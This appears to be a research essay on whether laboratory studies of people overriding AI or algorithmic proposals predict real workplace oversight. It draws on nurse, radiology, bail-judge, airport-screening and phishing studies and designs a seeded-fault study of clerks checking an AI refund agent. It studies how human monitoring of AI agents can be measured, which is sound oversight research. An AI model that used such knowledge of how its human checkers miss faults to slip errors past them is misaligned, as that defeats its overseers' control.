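To calculate a detection rate at work, researchers need to know which proposals were faulty, and the simplest way is to plant one without telling anybody. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling did this in 1966, using a doctor's order rather than a machine's proposal. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, introduced himself as a doctor none of them had met, and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. The label gave a daily maximum of 10 mg, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules did not allow telephone orders. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses set about giving the pills, which were in fact harmless, before a hidden observer stopped them.

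The nurses did not know they were in a study, so they could not have been trying to help it. Simply Psychology concludes that there were no demand characteristics, which is true if the term covers only the researchers' wishes. Orne and Whitehouse's wider definition would also include what was expected of nurses on the ward. The nurses said afterwards that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused.

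About half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. If the one nurse who refused had also noticed, then the share who noticed the fault (n) was about 50%, and the share of those who acted on it (a) was about 9%. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, n was similar at about 45%, but a was about 88%. The programmers could act on a defect without defying anyone, whereas the nurses had to challenge a doctor. The estimates for the nurses are rough because they rest on what the nurses said after learning that they had nearly given an overdose.

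Hofling also had 33 student and graduate nurses at another hospital read the scenario and say what they would do. All but two said they would refuse, the opposite of what nurses did in the real situation. This questionnaire was close to what Orne called a non-experiment. A hospital that relied on one like it would greatly overestimate how often its staff would stop a dangerous order, though most of Hofling's respondents were students, and none had a doctor waiting on the phone.

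In 1977, Rank and Jacobson repeated the call with 18 nurses. Their caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Only two prepared to give the overdose. Even with samples this small, the fall from 95% to 11% is too large to be due to chance. But Rank and Jacobson changed all three conditions at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

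Hofling's study and Rank and Jacobson's both took place on real wards with nurses who did not know they were being studied, but obedience was higher in Hofling's, so there is no single field rate to compare with a laboratory's. In a 2020 simulation, Delaloye and colleagues had an actor playing a senior doctor give 48 emergency teams an incorrect drug order, and 24 teams followed it. That rate falls between the two field rates, so the simulation seems to have made people too defiant when compared with Hofling's study and too obedient when compared with Rank and Jacobson's. Milgram's laboratory result of 65% obedience also falls between the two field rates.

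### The same X-rays in the clinic and in a study

The nurse studies involved different people in different situations. Radiologists offer a closer comparison, because researchers can show them X-rays they once read for real patients. The radiologists were asked to find cancers, not to correct an AI system, so the results are mainly evidence about whether people notice faults.

*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compares nine experienced radiologists' original decisions to call women back for further tests with their decisions on the same mammograms, the breast X-rays used in screening, in a retrospective experiment. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (P = .035) and differed less from one another. If radiologists who want to help a study try harder, the extra effort did not make up for whatever the experiment lacked.

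Laboratory studies often give readers less information than they have in the clinic. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that radiologists in two earlier comparisons had ultrasound images, computer-aided diagnosis or other aids in the clinic but not in the test. They therefore kept the information in the two settings as similar as they could. Ten expert readers in Australia each reread 200 mammograms that they had reported in the previous five years. When the patients' earlier images were available, agreement between the two readings was 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.77 that another group achieved by reading the same images twice under identical test conditions.

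Soh and colleagues found that readers performed somewhat better in the test than in the clinic, the reverse of the earlier result. They suspect that the readers caught more cancers when tested, although the difference in detection rate was not significant.

The way they chose the images could produce such an improvement by itself. They aimed to show each reader 10 cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and 10 that the reader had missed, and they managed this for five of the ten readers. That fixes the clinical detection rate for those sets at 50%, however good the reader normally is. A radiologist who usually catches 70% of such cancers would go from 50% to about 70% on a second reading without trying any harder. When five other experts read one of these sets, their median detection rate was 70%.

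Moving the test to the workplace seems to make little difference. *Radiologist Self-training* compares 325 readings of standard test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own clinics, and finds no significant difference overall. But everyone in both places knew it was a test, so the comparison measures the effect of location, not the effect of being tested.

A well-designed test of expert visual judgement can come fairly close to clinical behaviour. A test is most likely to make people look worse than they are when it leaves out information they would normally consult. The refund supervisor would be at a similar disadvantage in a study that hid a customer's payment history, which she could open in another window at work.

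### Wrong scores in a child-welfare office

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study a fault that occurred at work without anyone planting it. In August 2016, the county gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each case's risk from 1 to 20. Staff used the score, the call and the county's records to decide whether to investigate a family. If the predicted risk that a child would end up in care was high enough, the tool marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. The county later discovered that a technical fault had given some cases the wrong score.

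De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. The workers had clearly been using the tool, since they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory mark, compared with 58% of similar cases before the tool arrived. But they did not follow it blindly. They investigated 66% of all the cases it marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

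Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory marks and 43% of mistaken ones. They must have overridden slightly fewer than 34% of the correct marks, so their d′, the index of how well they told the two apart, was about 0.24 or somewhat more, which is weak. However, a mistaken mark only means that the algorithm would have given a lower score with the right data, and the family may still have needed a visit.

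Workers did better with risks that the tool had underestimated. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They could have done this without noticing that any score was wrong, because someone who paid more attention to a worrying call than to a middling score would make the same choices.

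De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers could not ethically have planted such errors, and that workers might treat hypothetical calls in a laboratory differently from real allegations of abuse. They think several features of the job helped. Staff could still see the correct records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Most participants in laboratory studies have neither advantage. Workers hired after the tool arrived may also lack experience of deciding without it, so the result from 2016 and 2017 might not hold in the same office today.

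### Judges who override often, and often badly

Judges in American courts also receive risk scores and often depart from them. This seems to be the opposite of the over-reliance in many laboratory studies, but frequent departures are not necessarily good oversight.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large city on the East Coast of the United States. The judges had to decide whom to release before trial, considering only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. An algorithm scored that risk and recommended release or detention.

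Researchers cannot easily tell whether a judge's overrides were right, because nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The fair comparison is with releasing the 80 whom the algorithm rates safest, but she has kept some of those in jail. The court that Angelova and colleagues studied assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so similar defendants had come before more lenient judges. The researchers used the behaviour of those defendants after release to estimate the missing outcomes.

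By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% beat the algorithm and seem to have made better use of information it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health or finances. The less accurate judges were more likely to overreact to events such as hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

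A laboratory would struggle to reproduce that overreaction as a motive, because a participant who wrongly releases an imaginary defendant has no reason to think about the case the next morning. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines another motive peculiar to the job, judges' concern about legitimacy. Scores that misrepresent a defendant's risk can undermine the standing of the officials who use them, so a judge may depart from a score partly to protect confidence in her court, even if she has no better prediction of her own.

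Judges may also care about things the algorithm does not measure. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied risk scores in sentencing, where judges may legitimately consider more than the risk of another crime. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggested other aims. The researchers detected no improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment from the tool's use. In their simulations, strict adherence reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for young people, so judges who wanted to be lenient with them had a reason to override.

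Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* seems to contradict this. It describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, in which judges who relied on such scores imposed much less jail time but also appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. Both results could be true if shorter sentences for low-risk offenders came with longer ones for others.

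Because a judge can have several aims, her override rate is a poor measure of her vigilance. In a laboratory study with planted faults, an override is right or wrong by design, but in court it may be a correction, a mistake or a disagreement about what sentencing is for. Override rates are also a poor measure of vigilance in hiring. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who overrode a hiring algorithm more often hired worse employees.

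### Robots in public

Strangers who meet a robot in the street don't have the responsibilities that nurses, radiologists and judges have to the people they deal with, and they can treat it much more roughly than people do in a laboratory. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, mention three cases. People in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a robot that was trying to hitch a lift. Visitors to schools, shopping malls and stations blocked and kicked a robot called Robovie. A drunk man assaulted a K5 security robot in a car park in California.

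Bartneck and Keijsers think people are unlikely to bully a robot in a controlled experiment, because they are self-conscious and want to make a good impression. This fits the apprehensive participant, who wants to look normal, better than the good participant, who wants to help. People do destroy a robot when an experimenter orders them to, as the mallet study also found, but Bartneck and Keijsers accept that such experiments may measure obedience instead of abuse. An experimenter can therefore suppress aggression that people would otherwise show, and can also produce it by asking for it.

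The cases from public places can't show how common such aggression is, since nobody counted the people who walked past. They also involve people a study would exclude, such as those who were drunk. Most are poor examples of overriding, because people who block a robot's path do halt it, but usually not because it was doing anything wrong. A worker responsible for a warehouse robot would have to explain any damage to her employer, so she may be about as reluctant to stop it as a laboratory participant, and more reluctant than a vandal.

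### Which way laboratory results err

The direction of the error depends on the task:

| Task | What the laboratory probably does | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an agent's work for faults that participants know may be there | Overstates detection | Users at work have less reason to expect a fault, and can switch checks off |
| Approving an agent's commands without any warning of a test | Could err either way | Testers see every prompt, but have little to lose |
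| Refusing a senior person's unsafe order | Errs in no consistent direction | Refusal on real wards ranged from 5% to 89% |
| Reading medical images | Comes close, or understates detection | Some studies withhold information that clinics provide |
| Departing from a risk score | Understates how often officials do it | Officials have their own information and aims |
| Stopping or damaging a robot unprompted | Understates it | Participants wait for instructions and want to look good |

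Only the radiology studies compare the same people on the same cases, so the comparisons in the other rows are less reliable. The row on risk scores also covers only how often people override. The bail judges often overrode their algorithm but did not improve on it, so a laboratory study that records fewer overrides than occur in the field may still overstate how well people use them.

### Other explanations for a gap

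A reliable gap between override rates in the laboratory and the field would not prove that participants were trying to please the researchers, because stakes, skill and workload also differ. A judge may release someone who then commits a violent crime, a student in an experiment lacks a hotline worker's experience, and a developer may face hundreds of prompts a day while a participant faces six tasks. Any of these differences could change the override rate even if people's wish to cooperate stayed the same.

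The frequency of faults is easy to overlook, and it can produce a large gap without any change in motive or skill. Take an overseer with a d′ of 1.5, who wants to make as few mistakes as possible and considers a missed fault exactly as bad as a wrong rejection. Under the standard signal detection model, with normal curves of equal spread, she does best by rejecting a proposal when the evidence of a fault is stronger than

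λ = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of proposals that are faulty, and the evidence has an average of 0 for sound proposals and d′ for faulty ones. The rarer faults are, the higher she should set this threshold, because more of her suspicions will be false alarms:

| | In the study | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals that are faulty | 50% | 10% |
| Best threshold (λ) | 0.75 | 2.21 |
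| Faulty proposals she rejects | 77% | 24% |
| Sound proposals she rejects | 23% | 1% |

Her detection rate is 53 percentage points lower at work, although she is equally skilled and keen to be right in both places. If she kept the threshold from the study, she would catch 77% of faults at work too, but she would make mistakes on about 23% of all proposals instead of 9%. A critic who compared only the detection rates might conclude that she had been performing for the researchers.

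## What a valid study of override behaviour would need

Researchers can meet most of the objections to override studies by changing how they run them, but each change has a cost:

| Requirement | Threat it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A real task whose outcome the participant cares about | People ignore a fault because nothing is at stake | Researchers need an employer's help and lose control over the work |
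| A clear right to stop the AI | People do nothing because they lack permission or don't know how | Explaining the right may hint that the study is about stopping |
| A real price for stopping and for failing to stop | People reject or approve everything because it costs them nothing | Someone has to bear the delays and losses |
| Faults about as rare as in working life | People are alert only because the test is full of faults | The study needs many people or many weeks |
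| No researcher who visibly benefits from either choice | People choose what they think the researcher wants | An outside team costs more and knows the work less well |
| Separate measures of noticing and acting | Researchers mistake reluctance for inattention | Extra questions may make people more alert |
| Matched fault-free trials | Researchers mistake general suspicion for skill | Some sound work gets held up |

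Employers should establish workers' right to stop the AI well before a study begins. If refund clerks learn when they are hired that they may pause the AI agent without asking permission, researchers don't have to mention it on the day of the study. Clerks also need practice with the controls. In the German experiment with the pleading robot, half of the people who tried to switch it off needed more than one attempt.

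The prices have to be realistic relative to each other. The overseer with a d′ of 1.5, who did best by catching only 24% of faults when 10% of proposals were faulty, considered a missed fault exactly as bad as a wrong rejection. More generally, her best threshold is

λ = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)R / (pM)] / d′

where p is the share of faulty proposals, R the cost of a wrong rejection and M the cost of a missed fault. If a missed fault costs nine times as much, the logarithm is zero, the threshold falls to 0.75 and she catches 77%. A study with the wrong prices could therefore misjudge her detection rate by 53 points without any demand effect.

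How often the AI is wrong also affects whether a safeguard seems to work. In some earlier experiments on checking AI answers, an adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead used questions that their AI model answered correctly 75% of the time, and told participants it was right most of the time. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Suppose a safeguard makes people 10 points more accurate when the AI is wrong and 2 points less accurate when it is right. The safeguard raises overall accuracy by 4 points if the AI is wrong half the time and by 1 point if it is wrong a quarter of the time, but lowers accuracy by almost 2 points if the AI is wrong 1% of the time.

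### Hidden tests in other industries

Airports, crime laboratories and companies worried about email fraud already hide tests in people's ordinary work. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's belongings. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images.

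When 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged that 34% had a visual flaw or showed an implausible scene. In earlier interviews, screeners had mentioned guns lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide one. A screener who learns to recognise such images will score well without getting better at finding guns. Researchers who seed faults in an AI agent's work should therefore copy mistakes the agent has made.

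The 88% also leaves out the harmless bags that screeners stopped. Stopping a harmless bag leads to a needless second search, and *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* lists this mistake as one of the four possible outcomes of a screening decision.

Airports use the images partly because screeners become less inclined to report a threat when threats are very rare. The tests therefore tend to improve the behaviour they measure. An employer who keeps seeding faults indefinitely may get the same benefit, but the results won't apply to a company that seeds none.

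Who runs the tests also seems to matter. The US Transportation Security Administration has local staff send people through checkpoints with prohibited items. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. Grover (2016) explained in *Aviation Security*, testimony from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), that officials already suspected the local tests were not staying secret, but had not established the cause of the gap, which later narrowed. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover federal teams had got weapons or explosives past American screeners 95% of the time. Catching these teams is too different from spotting a projected image for a comparison of the failure rates to measure a demand effect, but the contrast is a reason not to treat one kind of hidden test as a general measure of vigilance.

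At the Houston Forensic Science Center, a separate quality division invents cases and submits them as if they came from the police (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 861 of these cases, not counting 40 checks that examiners knew about, and had recognised 51 (6%) as tests. The handwriting on some forms was too neat, so quality staff started writing with their non-dominant hands. One examiner correctly guessed that a case was a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

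Analysts who spot a test get a gift card, and those who wrongly report one pay $1. This gives them a reason to admit their suspicions, which participants in most experiments lack. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives also made analysts hyperaware of the programme.

All of the Houston cases had satisfactory results, which would be a problem in an experiment. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* argues that a test has to distinguish the best performers from the worst, which requires items of varied difficulty. Satisfactory results can also include many inconclusive answers. In the 51 firearms cases analysed in *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022), examiners never wrongly matched or wrongly ruled out a gun, but they answered "inconclusive" for 74% of the pairs that came from different guns and 31% of the pairs that came from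 the same gun. Some of the evidence was deliberately poor, so "inconclusive" may often have been the right answer. Researchers need to decide in advance whether similar caution, such as a clerk passing a doubtful refund to her manager, counts as an override.

Simulated phishing tests, in which employers send staff imitations of fraudulent emails, reach far more people. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied a company that sent eight of them to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Employees knew that the company ran such exercises, but not that researchers were studying them. They clicked on 5.7% of the emails and reported about 9%. In the remaining 85% or so of cases, nobody knows whether the employee recognised the fraud and deleted the email or never read it. The same uncertainty arises when an AI agent keeps running until someone stops it, because a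 person who doesn't stop it may have checked its work or never looked at it.

The company also randomly assigned warnings to emails. Employees clicked on about 10% of emails without a warning, compared with 3% to 4% of those with one. They were probably not trying to please the researchers, because they did not know about the study and could not see what their colleagues received.

### One design worked through

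Suppose an AI agent proposes refunds at a retailer, where each clerk checks about 100 proposals a day and 1% of them are wrong. The clerks agree in advance that an outside research team may occasionally add a harmless faulty proposal to their queue without saying when. Each clerk gets one every two weeks on average, or one in 1,000 proposals, and the software blocks the payment if she approves it. She can't tell the added faults from real ones, so she has the same reasons to stop them.

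Keeping the timing secret matters because people may give a known test special treatment. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* mentions anecdotal reports of laboratories that stop other work and recalibrate their instruments when a test sample arrives.

The team uses two types of fault. A duplicate refund is visible on the main screen, while a refund for an item returned too late is visible only if the clerk opens the customer's order history. Each type is matched with valid refunds that look similar. Two identical refunds may be for two identical jackets, and a note in the order history may show that a manager approved a late return. The team should pilot all of these cases first. Fraune, Leite and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts*, recommend pilot tests especially for judging how difficult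 a task is.

Managers tell a randomly chosen half of the clerks that the priority is to clear the queue quickly, and tell the other half that it is to avoid mistakes. The managers have to mean it and set targets to match, because clerks would soon notice if they didn't.

To measure whether a clerk notices a fault separately from whether she acts on it, the software sometimes asks her, just after she decides, whether anything about the refund looked wrong. Only the researchers see her answer. If the question follows 2% of ordinary proposals and half of the seeded faults, she will be asked about roughly 40 ordinary proposals for every seeded fault, so she can infer little from being asked. The software also records whether she opened the order history.

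About 100 clerks from other branches serve as quasi-controls. They read the consent form, one of the manager's messages and some sample screens, then say what they think the researchers hope to find and predict how many faults of each type their colleagues will reject.

### Telling a demand effect from a response to the manager

A clerk who rejects more refunds because her manager has asked for caution is behaving as employees normally do. Her caution is a demand effect only if she is being cautious for the researchers' benefit. To separate the two, the team can send a weekly reminder that the study is running to a random half of the clerks who received each message. The others will probably think about the study less as the weeks pass.

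| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The caution message raises rejections only among clerks who get reminders, as the quasi-controls predicted | A demand effect |
| Reminders raise rejections equally under both messages | The study makes everyone more suspicious, but does not explain the effect of the message |
| The message works equally well without reminders, and the results differ from the quasi-controls' predictions | Little sign of a demand effect |
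| The message works equally well without reminders, and the results match the predictions | Undecided, since clerks may be responding to their manager or to a study they still remember |

The two types of fault help show how the caution message changed the clerks' work. If the message only makes them more willing to reject, they will turn down more duplicates, but also more of the sound refunds that look like duplicates. They will catch few extra late returns, because they won't have opened the order history. If the message makes them check more carefully, they will catch more late returns without rejecting more sound refunds. Clerks might also check more carefully to please the researchers, so this pattern rules out a demand effect only if it also appears without reminders.

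Reminders may make a clerk keener to catch faults while also reminding her that a fault may be fake, and the two effects could cancel out. Asking clerks whether they noticed a fault would distinguish those who missed it from those who let it pass because they thought it was probably a test.

### How many people the study needs

For the main analysis, the researchers count only each clerk's first seeded fault, before experience with the tests can affect her. To compare two groups with expected detection rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each is

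n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 14% and 24%,

n = 7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.1824) / 0.01 ≈ 238

or 476 clerks in all.

That is enough to test whether the caution message works, but not whether it works better on duplicates than on late returns, or better with reminders than without. Those questions compare two effects, each with its own sampling error. To detect a 10-point difference between the effects, the researchers need

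n = 7.84 × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four groups] / 0.10²

If the rates in all four groups are near 14% or 24%, the sum is about twice as large as before, so each group needs about 476 people. There are also twice as many groups, so the total is about 1,900, four times the original number. With only 476 clerks in total, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 20 points between the effects, but would often miss a difference of 10.

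Few retailers have 1,900 clerks doing the same job. The researchers could use several seeded faults per clerk, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each clerk provides m decisions with a correlation of ρ, the number of decisions needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With four faults per clerk and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6. The simple comparison then needs 381 decisions per group, or about 96 clerks instead of 238, and takes about eight weeks.

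The same formula can also increase the number of clerks needed. Clerks who sit together will compare their managers' messages, so researchers may have to give everyone in a team the same one. With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the factor is 1.95, so the simple comparison needs about 465 clerks per group even with one fault each.

### Consent, debriefing and trust

In the phishing study, employees gave no specific consent and got no general debriefing afterwards. Lain and colleagues justified this by the low risk and by the company's existing programme of exercises. Asking the refund clerks for consent is fairer, but it reveals that the study is about catching faults. The researchers can measure how much this matters by seeding faults for some clerks immediately and for others only after three months. If the second group catches fewer faults, the consent form was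 probably keeping the first group alert.

Employees may also find it hard to refuse a study that their employer supports. Someone outside the company should therefore collect the consent forms, managers should not learn who declined, and nobody should use the results in appraisals. Clerks need to be able to withdraw later without giving a reason. Those who agree to take part may be more confident than their colleagues, in which case the study would overestimate the detection rate for the whole workforce.

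Researchers should normally wait until the end to tell clerks which faults they missed, because immediate feedback could change how they work, and not necessarily for the better. In the phishing study, employees sent to a training page after a mistake later clicked more often than the comparison group (3,593 clicks against 3,087). Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given them a false sense of security. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, also found that training had limited value in an eight-month experiment with over 19,500 healthcare employees. heise online reported the size of the benefit in *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*.

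A delay of several weeks is acceptable only if the faults cause no distress in the meantime. In 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz sent a phishing test about an Ebola case on campus. According to TechRadar's *The worst security test ever?*, the university apologised for causing panic and potentially undermining trust in public health messages, and its health centre had to assure people there were no cases. AP reported that Oregon Health & Science University apologised for a test that offered staff up to $7,500 for COVID-related hardship. ITPro describes anger at a Canadian health board over a similar test that falsely offered paid leave.

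Realism does not excuse a test that frightens people or raises their hopes, even though real criminals use such lures and the Oregon university had copied a real scam. A duplicate refund does neither, but a false report that the agent had emptied customers' bank accounts would be much more stressful, so researchers should run that test as an openly simulated exercise.

Even harmless tests make people suspicious if there are too many of them. When a clerk notices a fault, the chance that it is real is

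r / (r + s)

where r is the rate of real faults and s the rate of seeded ones. With 1% real and 0.1% seeded faults, the chance is 91%, so she has good reason to act. But if the agent improves until only one proposal in 10,000 is wrong, and the researchers keep seeding one in 1,000, the chance falls to 9%. The expected loss from a $200 error is then only $18, which she may not think worth the trouble of stopping the agent.

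Researchers can seed fewer faults and run the study for longer, or they can impose consequences for missing a seeded fault, as airports do when they send screeners for retraining. The consequences would keep clerks careful, but partly because the clerks would want to pass the tests.

Repeated tests also make it harder to interpret changes over time. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) warns that data from phishing campaigns mix people's stable vulnerability with real changes in behaviour. A clerk who misses three faults in a row may have become careless or may have been careless from the start. Researchers can tell these apart only by following the same people and randomising the order of the faults.

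### What researchers should disclose

A report on the study should reproduce everything participants read or heard, including the recruitment notice, the consent form, the manager's messages and the screens, because small differences in wording matter. In the pleading-robot experiment, some participants took the loudspeaker message as an instruction, while others thought the same message gave them a free choice.

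Readers also need to know what participants thought the study was about. The researchers should ask participants this as an open question before explaining the purpose, report who asked it, and give the results separately for people who guessed correctly, guessed wrongly or had no idea. They should also report how many seeded faults clerks recognised as tests, and when during the study they did so.

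The results should include how many faults were seeded, how many of them clerks noticed, rejected and passed to a manager, and how many sound refunds clerks rejected. They should also explain any missing data. Grover found that nearly 14% of American airports had submitted no threat image results for the 2013 fiscal year, which made national trends unreliable. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for oversight arrangements that covers overseers' authority, responsibilities and rules for escalating a case. When they applied it to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other.

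Researchers should name their funders, because companies that sell AI agents and companies that sell monitoring tools may benefit from different results. UC San Diego lists the US National Science Foundation and Google among the funders of the healthcare phishing study. Researchers should also say whether participants knew who funded the study, since this could affect what they thought it was meant to find.

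Disclosing what decision depends on the result is just as important. Anthropic used its testers' low refusal rate to justify letting software review most commands by default, and said so openly. A retailer that hopes to save money by removing its clerks would similarly find a low detection rate convenient. Before the study begins, the retailer should state what rate would lead it to keep the clerks, and it should let the outside team publish the result whatever it is.

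Some details may have to stay private, because a full list of the faults that clerks miss would help fraudsters. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report on airport tests, omitted the test results because the government considered them classified or sensitive. A retailer has less reason for secrecy and could publish the detection rates while showing the faults only to independent reviewers.
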